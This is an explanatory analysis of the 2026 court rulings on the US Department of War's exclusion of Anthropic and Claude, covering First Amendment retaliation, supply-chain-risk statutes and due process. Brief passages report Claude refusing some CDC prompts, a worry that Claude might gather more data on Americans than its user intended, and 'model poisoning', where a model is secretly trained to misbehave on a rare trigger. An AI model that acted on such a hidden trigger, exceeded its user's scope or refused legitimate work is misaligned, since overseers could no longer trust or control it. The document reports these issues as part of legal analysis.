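# What the August 2026 Anthropic Ruling Means for AI Developers That Limit Government Use

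## What did Anthropic refuse, and how did the government respond?

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco. Its main product, Claude, is a family of large language models, which learn patterns from large amounts of text and can then answer questions, write code or, with access to other software, carry out tasks without step-by-step direction. In early 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of War (the name the Department of Defense has used since September 2025) disagreed over two limits on military use of Claude. Anthropic's contract terms forbade the military to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets with no human involved. The Department wanted both limits removed. Anthropic refused and publicly defended its refusal. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using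 Claude, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply chain risk and forbade military contractors to do business with it.

Two courts have ruled on that response. On August 27, 2026, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, held most of it unlawful in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the August ruling. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld an exclusion of Claude that rested on a different statute in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the September ruling. Much of the courts' disagreement is about how to separate events that came within days of each other: Anthropic turned down a contract term, publicly criticized the Department's position, and then stood to lose far more than the contract.

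### Claude in government before the dispute

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Department started using Claude Gov, a set of models dedicated to national security users, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The Department's counterintelligence agency granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and a month later the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, agreed to make Claude Gov available to all three branches. Throughout this period, the Department's usage terms included the ban on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

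Those terms are one of three layers of protection Anthropic puts on the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, which researchers call alignment. It also runs monitoring software that detects harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. Finally, it requires customers to accept a usage policy, a contract that rules out particular applications.

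Only part of this applies to Claude Gov. Its monitor gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot change what the model does. Claude Gov's usage policy is also looser. By January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it kept the two limits. The policy is purely contractual, as Lin put it in the August ruling. If the Department had broken either limit, Anthropic would have had no technical means of stopping it and no direct way of finding out. Once a model is running on the Department's systems, the company cannot alter it or shut it down.

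Training is harder to classify because it stays in the model wherever the model runs. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the September ruling, noted that Anthropic has blocked Claude from tasks such as making biological or nuclear weapons, and that it trains Claude on a "constitution", a written set of principles that includes respect for privacy and political freedom. Lin distinguished more sharply between the products, writing that when Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, the agency was using the commercial model, not the version tailored for government.

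### The demand, and the two limits Anthropic kept

In fall 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's AI platform. The Department told Anthropic to remove every usage limit and to accept a clause letting the Department and its contractors and subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". (On January 9, 2026 Hegseth ordered an "any lawful use" clause into all of the Department's AI contracts.) Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two. From December 4 to March 4 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, traded emails and draft contract language. Amodei offered more than once to help the Department move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

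Anthropic gave different kinds of reasons for its two limits, and its argument on weapons is mainly about reliability. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) supported the partially autonomous weapons now used in Ukraine and acknowledged that fully autonomous ones may prove critical to national defense. He objected that today's models make too many mistakes to select and engage targets with no human in the loop, and that the necessary guardrails do not yet exist. He added that the Department had not accepted Anthropic's offer of joint research on the problem. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its lawsuit in San Francisco, adds that the company has never tested Claude for either forbidden use.

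The argument against surveillance is mainly about the law. Amodei pointed out that the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but a capable model can automatically combine millions of them into a picture of a person's whole life, and can do this for a whole population. Legislatures did not have this in mind when they wrote the current rules. If those rules allow it, a clause permitting every lawful use would allow it too. Better models would make this problem worse, although they would weaken the case against autonomous weapons. In his emails to the Department, Amodei also raised a technical worry that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

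Anthropic also said that it kept both limits because it cared about them. It told the court that giving them up would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded".

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, DW reported. This did not fully address Amodei's concern, which was about surveillance that is legal now. The Department's real objection was to a supplier having a veto over lawful military operations. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, later wrote that the military needs full access to any model inside its sensitive systems and that operational control belongs to the president and the Department, in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* (2026).

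In his declaration in the San Francisco case, Michael gave an example of the veto he feared. He wrote that Anthropic's leaders said at a December 4 meeting that the Department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic rejected this description. Amodei wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the limits concern broad areas of use, and that operational decisions belong to the military, not to any private company.

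### From the ultimatum to the formal designations

On February 24, 2026, Amodei and other Anthropic representatives met Hegseth. Anthropic's head of policy described the meeting to the court, and nobody disputes the account. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said the Department had other vendors who had never raised them. He said that unless Anthropic accepted "all lawful uses" by 5:00 p.m. on February 27, the Department would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Department, the Department's partners and every other agency. He added that the Department might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without limits.

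By then the dispute was public. Amodei had published a long essay in January calling for hard limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and had discussed the subject in an interview with The New York Times on February 12. Officials had also spoken to the press. On February 26, Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept the demand. Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026) reported the company's statement that the Department's latest contract language had "made virtually no progress" on the two limits.

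At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, the president posted on Truth Social what Lin's order calls the Presidential Directive. He told every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology" but allowed agencies such as the Department of War six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during those six months.

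Hegseth posted his own order, the Hegseth Directive, on X at 5:14 p.m. He directed the Department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and required Anthropic to keep serving the Department for up to six months. He also declared that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". This ban is called the secondary boycott because it falls on third parties. For example, a company that sold trucks to the Army could no longer use Claude even to answer its civilian customers' emails. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" and of trying "to seize veto power" over military operations.

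Agencies complied within hours. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its platform, the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude, and State Department officials passed on instructions to cancel everything with the company. The same day, Anthropic promised to sue. It told customers in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that he had no authority for the boycott and that a designation could affect only their work on his department's contracts.

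The following week, on the morning of March 4, Michael was still emailing Amodei about a contract, writing "I think we are very close here." That evening Anthropic received two documents, both dated March 3, in which the Department formally designated it a supply chain risk under two statutes.

One law was 10 U.S.C. § 3252 (Section 3252), which grew out of a 2010 law and applies only to the military. It lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or for commanding forces, because of the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert them. The other was 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (Section 4713), part of a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing. Civilian agencies can also use it, and it defines the risk as sabotage or manipulation of information technology by "any person". Both laws require the official in charge to determine in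 writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

Neither document included everything in Hegseth's post. Amodei said on March 5 that the Section 3252 letter covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of the Department's contracts. The Section 4713 exclusion was similarly limited. Under it, the Department canceled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and barred contractors from using the company as a subcontractor on military work, but contractors could still use Claude for other clients, as the D.C. Circuit noted in its April 8 order in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

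### Two statutes, two courts

Anthropic had little choice but to split its challenge into two cases, which it filed on March 9. Congress required challenges to Section 4713 exclusions to be filed in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days and barred other courts from hearing them, but it made no such rule for Section 3252. Anthropic's *Petition for Review* (2026), which began the Washington case, explains in a footnote that the company therefore challenged the Section 3252 designation in a district court. It challenged the two directives there as well.

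A district court is the trial level of the federal system, where a single judge examines the evidence and decides a case first. An appeals court, also called a circuit court, usually sits in panels of three judges and reviews earlier decisions. Most of those decisions come from district courts, but the one under review in the Section 4713 case came directly from the Department. Appeals from Lin's rulings go to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, not to the D.C. Circuit.

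Anthropic made much the same claims in both places. It alleged that officials had acted against it because of protected speech. This is First Amendment retaliation, and it is unlawful even where officials could have taken the same step for another reason. Anthropic also alleged that the government had denied it the notice and chance to answer that the Fifth Amendment usually requires before the government takes away a protected interest. Finally, it argued that the Department had exceeded its authority under the statutes and had acted in an "arbitrary and capricious" way, the legal term for an agency decision that ignores an important part of the problem or contradicts the agency's own evidence.

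Two more terms describe what the judges did. An injunction is a court order that forbids someone to do something, or requires it; a preliminary injunction lasts only while the case is going on. Summary judgment is a decision without a trial, available when the parties have no genuine dispute about the facts that matter and the law favors one side. Both Anthropic and the government asked Lin for summary judgment, and she heard them on July 30, in a hearing that Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, recorded for the legal publication Lawfare. The main outcomes were these:

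- March 26, 2026: Lin issued a preliminary injunction against both directives and the Section 3252 designation.
- April 8, 2026: the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the Section 4713 exclusion while it considered the case.
- August 27, 2026: Lin granted Anthropic summary judgment on most of its claims and held that it was entitled to a permanent injunction.
- September 25, 2026: the D.C. Circuit upheld the Section 4713 exclusion by two votes to one.

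On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

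## Did the court protect the refusal itself, or only speech about it?

In the August ruling, Lin protected what Anthropic said about its two usage limits, both in public and directly to the Department. She did not decide whether the company had a constitutional right to insist on the limits. She didn't need to, because she found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticizing them, and the First Amendment forbids that regardless of a company's rights over its contract terms. The undecided question matters most to a developer that refuses a military use and keeps quiet about it.

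### What Anthropic had to prove

A retaliation claim depends on motive. Under the Ninth Circuit's test, which Lin had to follow, Anthropic needed to prove that it had done something the Constitution protects, that the government's response would "chill a person of ordinary firmness" from continuing, and that the protected activity was a substantial motivating factor in the response.

The government disputed the first point, telling the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that "no speech or expressive conduct is at issue" because everything Anthropic said was connected to a contract negotiation. Lin responded by citing two Supreme Court cases in which business dealings and speech overlapped. In *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), the Court struck down compulsory union fees for public employees, reasoning that a union bargaining with the government over pay and benefits is speaking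 about matters of great public concern. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), a New York regulator had allegedly pressed insurers to stop doing business with the gun-rights group. The Court rejected the argument that an official who targets "business practices and relationships" is dealing only with conduct.

*Janus* is the more useful of the two for Anthropic, since a union states its demands in negotiations. Lin concluded that Anthropic was engaging in protected speech when it told the Department, "privately and publicly", about its limits and its practical and moral reasons for them. This goes further than her March 26 preliminary injunction, reproduced in *Anthropic vs. DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, where she found the protected activity in the public debate between the two sides. In August she also counted Amodei's statement of the company's position to Hegseth in person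 on February 24. A developer therefore does not have to go to the press for the First Amendment to protect its explanation.

The government did not dispute that its response would chill speech. Lin noted that the measures threatened to cripple Anthropic. Trade associations of government contractors had told her that their members feared similar treatment. A group of people working on AI had told her that the measures discouraged professional debate about AI's risks and benefits.

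The remaining question was motive, and Lin relied on what officials had said and on the form and timing of the punishment. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance", "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling". He and the president both said it had tried to "strong-arm" the military, which Lin read as a complaint about public pressure. She saw little in the private negotiations that the phrase could describe, since they had been respectful and Anthropic had offered to help the Department move to another supplier. She also thought that announcing the punishment on social media before the Department had begun the formal designation process made little sense unless officials wanted to make an example of the company.

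In a four-page memo written on March 2 to justify the designation, Michael said that Anthropic had "opted to publicly spat with DoW" and was behaving in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press". These lines are the best evidence in the case that officials acted on speech, because the memo was supposed to explain why Anthropic was a security risk.

The memo also gives other reasons. Michael wrote that the risk increased when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, and increased further when it asked for what he called an approval role in operations. He then brought up the press, followed by an Anthropic executive's question about the use of Claude in a military operation. Lin took the publicity to be the principal reason, but the memo can also be read as a list that starts with the refusal. The president's post has the same ambiguity. He accused Anthropic of trying to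 strong-arm the Department and "force them to obey their Terms of Service", which is a complaint about the contract.

### If Anthropic had refused in silence

Once Anthropic had proved that speech was a substantial motive, even if not the only one, the government had to show that it would have taken the same steps anyway. Showing that it *could* have taken them was not enough.

Government lawyers argued that the refusal alone explained the Department's actions. They said the Department "still would have assessed the same risk" if Anthropic had turned down the term without any public statement. They pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years, and that officials took no action against it until it refused to remove its limits.

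Lin's first answer relied on a filing from about the same time, in which the Department said it feared that Anthropic might "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model" to suit its moral views, whatever the contract allowed. In that case, Lin reasoned, signing would not have spared Anthropic the punishment, so the refusal cannot explain it. This inference is weaker than it looks, because on February 24 Hegseth had threatened the designation only if Anthropic did not accept the clause. If signing would have been enough, the refusal would be the trigger, not the speech. That position is awkward for the government, because it means the Department was using a security label as leverage in a negotiation.

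Her second answer was that the Department had used Claude with both limits in place for two years, and in that time had cleared Anthropic for classified work and consistently praised it. The government offered a single email, in which Michael mentioned trust, to show that trust had already come into question during the negotiations. Lin found that Michael was asking Anthropic to trust the Department. Nothing in the record described Anthropic as untrustworthy or as a supply chain risk before the dispute became public.

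The government and Lin both argued from what was new. The government pointed to the refusal, because Anthropic's advocacy was old, while Lin pointed to the public quarrel, because the limits were old. Both are partly right. Anthropic had long spoken about AI safety, but it had not previously criticized this demand by this customer. The limits had long been in the contract, but the Department had not asked Anthropic to drop them until fall 2025. Two quiet years are good evidence that the limits themselves alarmed nobody, but weaker evidence of how officials would react to a refusal after Hegseth had ordered an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract.

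The timing can also be read two ways. The punishment came one day after Amodei's public statement, and courts often treat such close timing as a sign of retaliation. But the punishment also came on the day Hegseth's deadline expired. Lin replied that Hegseth did not threaten the designation until after the dispute had reached the press.

Finally, the government argued that officials bent on punishing speech would not have kept negotiating after Anthropic went public. Lin thought Michael was still working on a deal by email while Hegseth and the president were preparing and announcing a punishment. She found it plausible that the government would have quietly signed a contract after making an example of Anthropic, which would mean officials could accept Anthropic's bargaining position and objected to the publicity. The D.C. Circuit later took the opposite view of motive, attributing the Section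 4713 exclusion to the refused contract term.

Some of this evidence fits either explanation, so it mattered a great deal that the government had the burden of proof. Even so, Lin could not grant summary judgment just because she found Anthropic's account more likely. She had to conclude that nobody could reasonably dispute it, which is a demanding standard when the question is why several officials acted as they did.

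### The government as customer and as sovereign

The government also argued that it was entitled to more leeway because Anthropic was its contractor. It relied on the rule from *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), in which a school board fired a teacher for criticizing it in a letter to a newspaper. The Supreme Court weighed the teacher's interest in speaking about public matters against the board's interest, as his employer, in running its schools efficiently, a test lawyers call Pickering balancing.

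In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Court extended the same approach to independent contractors. Umbehr hauled trash for a Kansas county and lost the work after he criticized its commissioners. Under that decision, in a dispute like Anthropic's, a contractor can sue if the government ends its contract because of its speech, but the government can defend itself by showing that its legitimate interests outweigh the contractor's right to speak.

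Lin held that Pickering balancing did not apply to Anthropic because Trump and Hegseth had used sovereign power, meaning the power to govern people in general. The earlier cases were about contractual power, such as ending a contract or declining to award one. Together, Trump and Hegseth permanently barred Anthropic from every federal agency and forbade military contractors to deal with it, even on unrelated business. An ordinary customer can stop buying from a supplier, but it cannot forbid other companies to buy from that supplier. Trump and Hegseth also publicly branded Anthropic an adversary, which Lin took as a warning to other AI companies and to defense contractors.

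Much of the July 30 hearing was about where to draw this line. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a spectator's account, reports that James Harlow, the Justice Department's lawyer, agreed that the government would be using sovereign power if it told Bank of America not to write code with Claude for work unrelated to any government contract. Lin then described a hypothetical in which a future administration buys surveillance drones from a company. When the company refuses to make lethal ones, the administration puts up billboards calling the firm and its chief executive "enemies of the state" and warning other businesses to stay away. Harlow said that Pickering would cover ending the contract, but that the billboards were closer to regulation.

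The government's main response was that Anthropic's case no longer involved a secondary boycott, since Hegseth had no legal authority to impose one. According to Parloff, Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, replied that Hegseth's post was still up for every contractor to read. Lin judged the measures as a whole and wrote that the government had conceded she should. In Parloff's account, the government's lawyer, Harlow, was more guarded and complained that Anthropic was lumping together defendants with separate powers. Whether the measures are judged together matters because the formal designation, taken alone, looks much more like a purchasing decision than the boycott does, and Mongan accepted that ordinary procurement decisions could fall under Pickering.

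Lin then concluded that Anthropic would win even if *Pickering* applied. A contractor qualifies for *Pickering* balancing only if it spoke on a matter of public concern. The government said Anthropic had merely objected to a "single contract". Lin disagreed because the company was discussing how far the government should go in using the most advanced AI, and was trying to reach the general public. She cited *Janus* again, reasoning that if state spending on employee benefits is a public matter when a union bargains over it, so are the limits on military AI.

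The government then had to show that its interests outweighed Anthropic's. Its argument was a chain of inferences from Anthropic's conduct. The company had questioned the Department's position and kept its usage limits, its commercial model had refused prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and one of its executives had asked about the use of Claude in a military operation. The government said the Department had therefore lost trust in Anthropic and so saw a substantial risk that the company would interfere with the Department's systems.

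Lin accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, but she objected that the measures went far beyond the risk. A fear that Anthropic might secretly tamper with military software does not explain a ban at agencies with no security role, or a boycott covering civilian business. She added that officials had kept dealing with Anthropic in ways that contradicted that fear.

### How much depended on the officials' own words

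The government pointed to a recent Ninth Circuit decision, *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump* (2026), which Lin said bore "no resemblance" to Anthropic's case. A union of federal workers had challenged an executive order as retaliation and lost. The hostile remarks in that case appeared in talking points that accompanied the order. The order itself contained no retaliatory language and had a "legitimate grounding in national security concerns", so the appeals court concluded the president would have issued it anyway. Trump and Hegseth, by contrast, expressed their hostility in the directives themselves, and Michael expressed his in the memo meant to justify the designation.

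This suggests that Anthropic owes much of its victory to how officials wrote. If Hegseth had signed a dry designation that cited only the refused clause, and nobody had posted anything, the case would have looked more like the union's. Calvert (2026) made a related point about the March order in *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks*, writing that officials "could have simply terminated Anthropic's contract and moved on."

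The Department may choose its AI supplier, but it may not base that choice on who has criticized the administration. Even a simple termination can therefore be unlawful, depending on the motive. At the hearing, Lin asked whether the government would violate the First Amendment by ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. Harlow said that Pickering would apply and that the government would find it hard to meet its burden, but he would not answer yes or no. In her order, Lin called this reluctance a sign of the "slippery slope ahead" and wrote that existing law already rules out any argument for such a termination.

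### What Lin left undecided

In a footnote at the end of her analysis, Lin listed arguments by Anthropic that she did not decide. Anthropic had also claimed content and viewpoint discrimination, in which the government singles out speech for its subject or the opinion it expresses. It had also claimed retaliation under the Petition Clause, the part of the First Amendment that protects the right to ask the government to remedy a grievance. Anthropic did not need a ruling on any of these because it had won on ordinary retaliation. They could matter again if an appeals court disagreed with Lin about the government's motive.

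Lin also did not hold that a usage limit is itself speech, and her reasoning shows that she did not assume it. If the First Amendment protected the refusal itself, the government would have been admitting a violation when it claimed that it would have punished a silent refusal in the same way. Lin instead treated that claim as a legitimate defense for which the government had too little proof. The government had not shown, she wrote, that Anthropic's "contracting position alone" would have led to the measures. If the government could show this about another developer, it would defeat a retaliation claim like Anthropic's, but it would still have to comply with the procurement statutes and the Fifth Amendment.

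A small change in wording between her two orders also shifts the emphasis toward speech. In March she wrote that officials had punished Anthropic for its "arrogance" in "being unwilling to compromise those beliefs", which comes close to saying that they had punished the refusal. In August she wrote that they had made an example of the company for its "arrogance" in "criticizing the government".

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that supported Anthropic in court, read the decision this narrowly. In *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026), EFF welcomed the result but acknowledged that Lin had left open whether a company's choices about the use of its technology "are protected speech in their own right". EFF had urged her to say that they are, so it had a strong reason to look for a broader holding.

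### Can a refusal be separated from its explanation?

Anthropic treated its refusal and its speech about the refusal as parts of the same claim. Its complaint presented the usage policy as an expression of the company's founding principle and accused Hegseth of punishing the company for both expressing its views and adhering to them, according to AEI's *Anthropic and First Amendment Retaliation*. Calvert likewise described the claim as one about "expressing—and sticking to" a viewpoint. But sticking to a view about a product can mean declining to sell it on certain terms, which companies do routinely and which is not usually considered speech.

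In *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (Dorf on Law, 2026), published the week Anthropic sued, constitutional law professor Michael Dorf uses a hypothetical company to test the distinction between a refusal and speech about it. The company sells humane animal traps to the National Park Service on condition that rangers use them only to relocate wolves and coyotes. The Service then asks for a contract that allows any lawful use, and the company suspects that it wants to kill the animals to benefit ranchers. The company resists, and the government penalizes it. In Dorf's view, the government has retaliated against the company's conduct, which was declining to take part in something it thought wrong. He writes that "the refusal itself is not speech," even though the company's reasons are moral and it may announce them loudly.

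Dorf compared this with employers who objected on religious grounds to covering contraception in their health plans. Those employers relied mainly on a statute that protects religious exercise, not on freedom of speech. He still thought Anthropic might win, because it could show that officials were also angry about what it had said. He quoted the same "WOKE" and "virtue-signaling" remarks that Lin later relied on, and her ruling fits his analysis closely. On this view, a conscientious supplier has no special free speech right to its contract terms, but it has the same right as anyone else to criticize the government without being punished.

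Refusal and speech are harder to separate in practice than the trap example suggests. A supplier cannot turn down a contract term without communicating something, and the customer will usually ask why. Lin protected that answer too, but the government may still act on the fact that it did not get the term it wanted. To find out whether it acted on the answer or on the missing term, a court would ideally compare Anthropic with a company that had refused the same clause and kept quiet. No such company appears in the record. Hegseth told Amodei that the Department's other vendors had never raised these concerns, so Lin had to infer from emails, posts and memos how officials would have treated a silent refusal.

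The government's argument about trust also makes it hard to separate the refusal from speech about it. Harlow said the case was not about Anthropic's speech and the Department had only used the company's statements as evidence of what it might do. He argued that AI models are too opaque to take apart and inspect like a rifle, so the military has to rely on the good faith of whoever trains them. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that Lin told him this was "really troubling" and seemed "at odds to me with the First Amendment". If criticism alone can show that a supplier is untrustworthy, the government can punish any critic by saying it has lost trust.

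Harlow does have a point, though, because courts let officials use a person's words as evidence of intent. If a developer announced that it would secretly train its next military model to fail at certain tasks, the Department could surely treat the announcement as such evidence. But Anthropic had said nothing of the kind. It had openly asked for two restrictions and offered to leave if the Department would not accept them. Mongan pointed out that a real saboteur would have agreed to everything.

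A broader theory would make the distinction between refusing and speaking much less important. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, and four other groups, including EFF and the libertarian Cato Institute, argued in a friend-of-the-court brief that Claude is "fundamentally expressive" (FIRE, 2026). People at Anthropic chose its training data and the principles in its constitution, and those choices determine what it will and won't write. The usage policy reinforces the same values. The groups compared this with *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated social media platforms' choices about which posts to show as a form of editing. On that basis, forcing Anthropic to drop its safeguards would be compelled speech, like making schoolchildren salute the flag, which the Court forbade in 1943. The government would then need an exceptionally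 strong justification, even in a national security case.

The theory works better for Claude's training than for the two limits in dispute. Those limits existed only in the contract, so deleting them would not have changed Claude's output. Harlow told her that the Department had never asked for a special model and wanted only to use the existing one without outside restrictions. The brief's own example, in which Claude chooses targets and launches missiles, also weakens the comparison with editing, because those acts are hard to describe as expression even when a language model performs them.

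Dorf was more cautious but did not dismiss the idea. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not require a website designer to create wedding sites with messages she disagreed with. Dorf thought Anthropic might have a similar argument because a language model, unlike an animal trap, is in a sense made of expression. He noted that the company had not made this claim in its complaint and said he did not know enough about how Anthropic customizes Claude to predict whether it would succeed.

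The argument would be strongest if the government ordered a developer to retrain a model to write things its makers had taught it not to write. Hegseth came closest to this on February 24, when he threatened to compel supply under the Defense Production Act. He did not carry out the threat, so Lin did not have to consider whether the Constitution would have allowed it.

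## What must the government show before it labels an American developer a security risk?

Lin ruled for Anthropic on other grounds besides retaliation. She held that the company did not fit the statutory definition of a supply chain risk, that the Department had skipped required steps, and that the government had given Anthropic no chance to respond. These holdings don't depend on Anthropic having criticized anyone, so a developer that quietly refuses a military use could rely on them too.

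### Covert sabotage and open disagreement

Congress wrote what became Section 3252 in 2010, out of concern that the globalization of the technology industry had exposed military networks to attack. The statute's definition covers the danger that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system to spy on, disrupt or degrade it. A Senate report on the bill described suppliers slipping "counterfeit or malicious code" into military systems. When the Department issued instructions for using the power in 2012, it named the likely culprits as "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

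In his March 2 memo, Michael argued that Anthropic met the definition because its usage limits restricted the military more than the law did, which gave the company an "operational veto". Lin, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, disagreed. She read the text to mean that Congress was concerned with covert acts and hacks, whereas Anthropic had openly taken a position on a contract. The Department could read the two limits, object to them and refuse to sign, which it could not do with hidden code.

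In court, the government's lawyers made a subtler argument that Anthropic's hostile public statements and an executive's question about a military operation suggested the company might turn to sabotage if it did not get its way. Lin saw no basis for that inference. Anthropic had been forthright about its terms, and the executive had only asked a question. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so Anthropic differed from other suppliers only in having asked questions and publicly explained its refusal. If that were enough to justify exclusion, Lin reasoned, a secretary could exclude any supplier he found too arrogant or too difficult to trust, and the statutory requirement that an exclusion be "necessary" would mean nothing.

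Courts usually defer to officials' predictions about security threats. Lin wrote that Anthropic would win even under maximum deference, because the Department had no "articulable basis" for suspecting covert sabotage. To meet this low standard, the Department would need a specific reason to suspect a supplier, but not proof that the supplier had tampered with anything. Lin also did not hold that only a foreign company can be an adversary, so an American developer caught hiding code in a military model could still face designation.

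Lin then asked why the Department needed the label, since it could simply have stopped buying Claude. The government answered that ordinary purchasing rules would not stop Anthropic from working as a subcontractor. Lin pointed out that Michael had not mentioned this problem in his memo. She also cited a regulation that bars contractors from giving debarred companies subcontracts worth more than $45,000. Her first point is stronger, because the regulation covers only companies that are already suspended, debarred or in a similar position, and it exempts commercial off-the-shelf products. Lin wrote only that the ordinary rules "appear to have mechanisms" for the problem.

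### Could Anthropic have sabotaged Claude?

Almost all of the government's evidence was in Michael's four pages. He wrote that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation". He feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it felt the military had crossed one of its limits. He also warned of "drift", in which Claude would degrade as Anthropic introduced new data, and of hidden biases and backdoors (concealed ways into a system). He did not explain how Anthropic would do any of this, and Lin found no explanation elsewhere in the record. She also found no evidence of the alleged risks in a vendor's due diligence report that the Department had obtained, which was dated two days after Hegseth's ultimatum.

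Anthropic submitted sworn declarations from its chief science officer and from Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector. The government did not dispute their account of the technology:

- Anthropic hands a model over to the Department or to a main contractor, and its role in deployment ends there. Afterward it has no access to the model and cannot see the Department's prompts.
- A deployed model is static, so it cannot degrade or change on its own.
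- Anthropic cannot update Claude as a company would update ordinary software. It has to train a new model to replace the old one.
- The Department and outside cloud companies test each new model before approving it, partly with prompts that imitate the work they want it to do. Anthropic does not run or supervise the tests.

The government gradually stopped claiming that Anthropic might switch off Claude in the middle of a battle, which a company with no access to the running model cannot do. On March 17, Michael told the court it was "reasonably likely" that the company's leaders would "alter or even shut off" the Department's use of Claude before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions of the model. By the summer, government lawyers were saying that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern" and describing the threat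 as "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might secretly build harmful behavior into a future version.

Poisoning is harder to rule out. Nobody can yet inspect a model's internal numbers and identify everything it has learned, and a developer could in principle train a model to misbehave only in response to a rare cue that testers never try. But the government offered no evidence that its own tests would miss such a flaw. It had also audited the Anthropic software already on its systems and did not claim to have found anything malicious. If it distrusted a new version, it could decline to install it.

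The government's larger difficulty is that any developer could poison a model. To single out Anthropic, the government needed a reason to think the company was more likely to do so than its competitors, and the only reason it gave was that it had lost trust in it.

### The steps the Department skipped

The government normally excludes a contractor by suspending or debarring it, and the contractor gets notice and a chance to respond. Section 3252 leaves those protections out. Lin presumed that this was because Congress had foreign enemies in mind, who mostly have no due process rights. Congress put other checks in their place, and the Department's regulations add one more. The Department had to do four things before it could designate Anthropic:

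- Hegseth had to consult procurement officials or other relevant officials. Two senior officials recommended the designation and wrote that they had consulted others in the Department. Lin did not find that Hegseth had missed this step.
- He had to determine in writing that the exclusion was necessary and that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. He repeated the statutory wording, but nothing in the record identified any alternative that the Department had considered.
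- He had to notify committees of Congress and discuss the milder measures he had considered. He sent six identical letters, and none contained that discussion.
- The under secretary for intelligence had to assess the risk. Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote the assessment instead, while he was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic.

Michael said that reorganizations in 2025 had made his office responsible for supply chain assessments of AI. Lin did not accept this, because the Department had never amended its regulation to give Michael the job and Michael did not say that the intelligence under secretary was unavailable. An intelligence official would presumably have had less at stake in the negotiation.

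The government argued that any errors were harmless, partly because Hegseth was so committed to his decision. Lin applied a strict test, under which an error is harmless only if it clearly had no bearing on the procedure or the result. She reasoned that Hegseth had committed himself based on the information he had, and might have changed his mind with better information. That is a generous view of Hegseth, since she also found signs that he had decided before the paperwork began. But the government's argument would have the odd effect of letting an official safely skip more of the required steps the earlier he made up his mind.

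### Notice and a chance to answer

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking away liberty or property without due process of law. An official's insult does not usually count as a loss of liberty, even if it damages a company's reputation. Under the stigma-plus test, the company must also show that the government took away a legal right, or that the stigma was severe enough to shut it out of its line of business.

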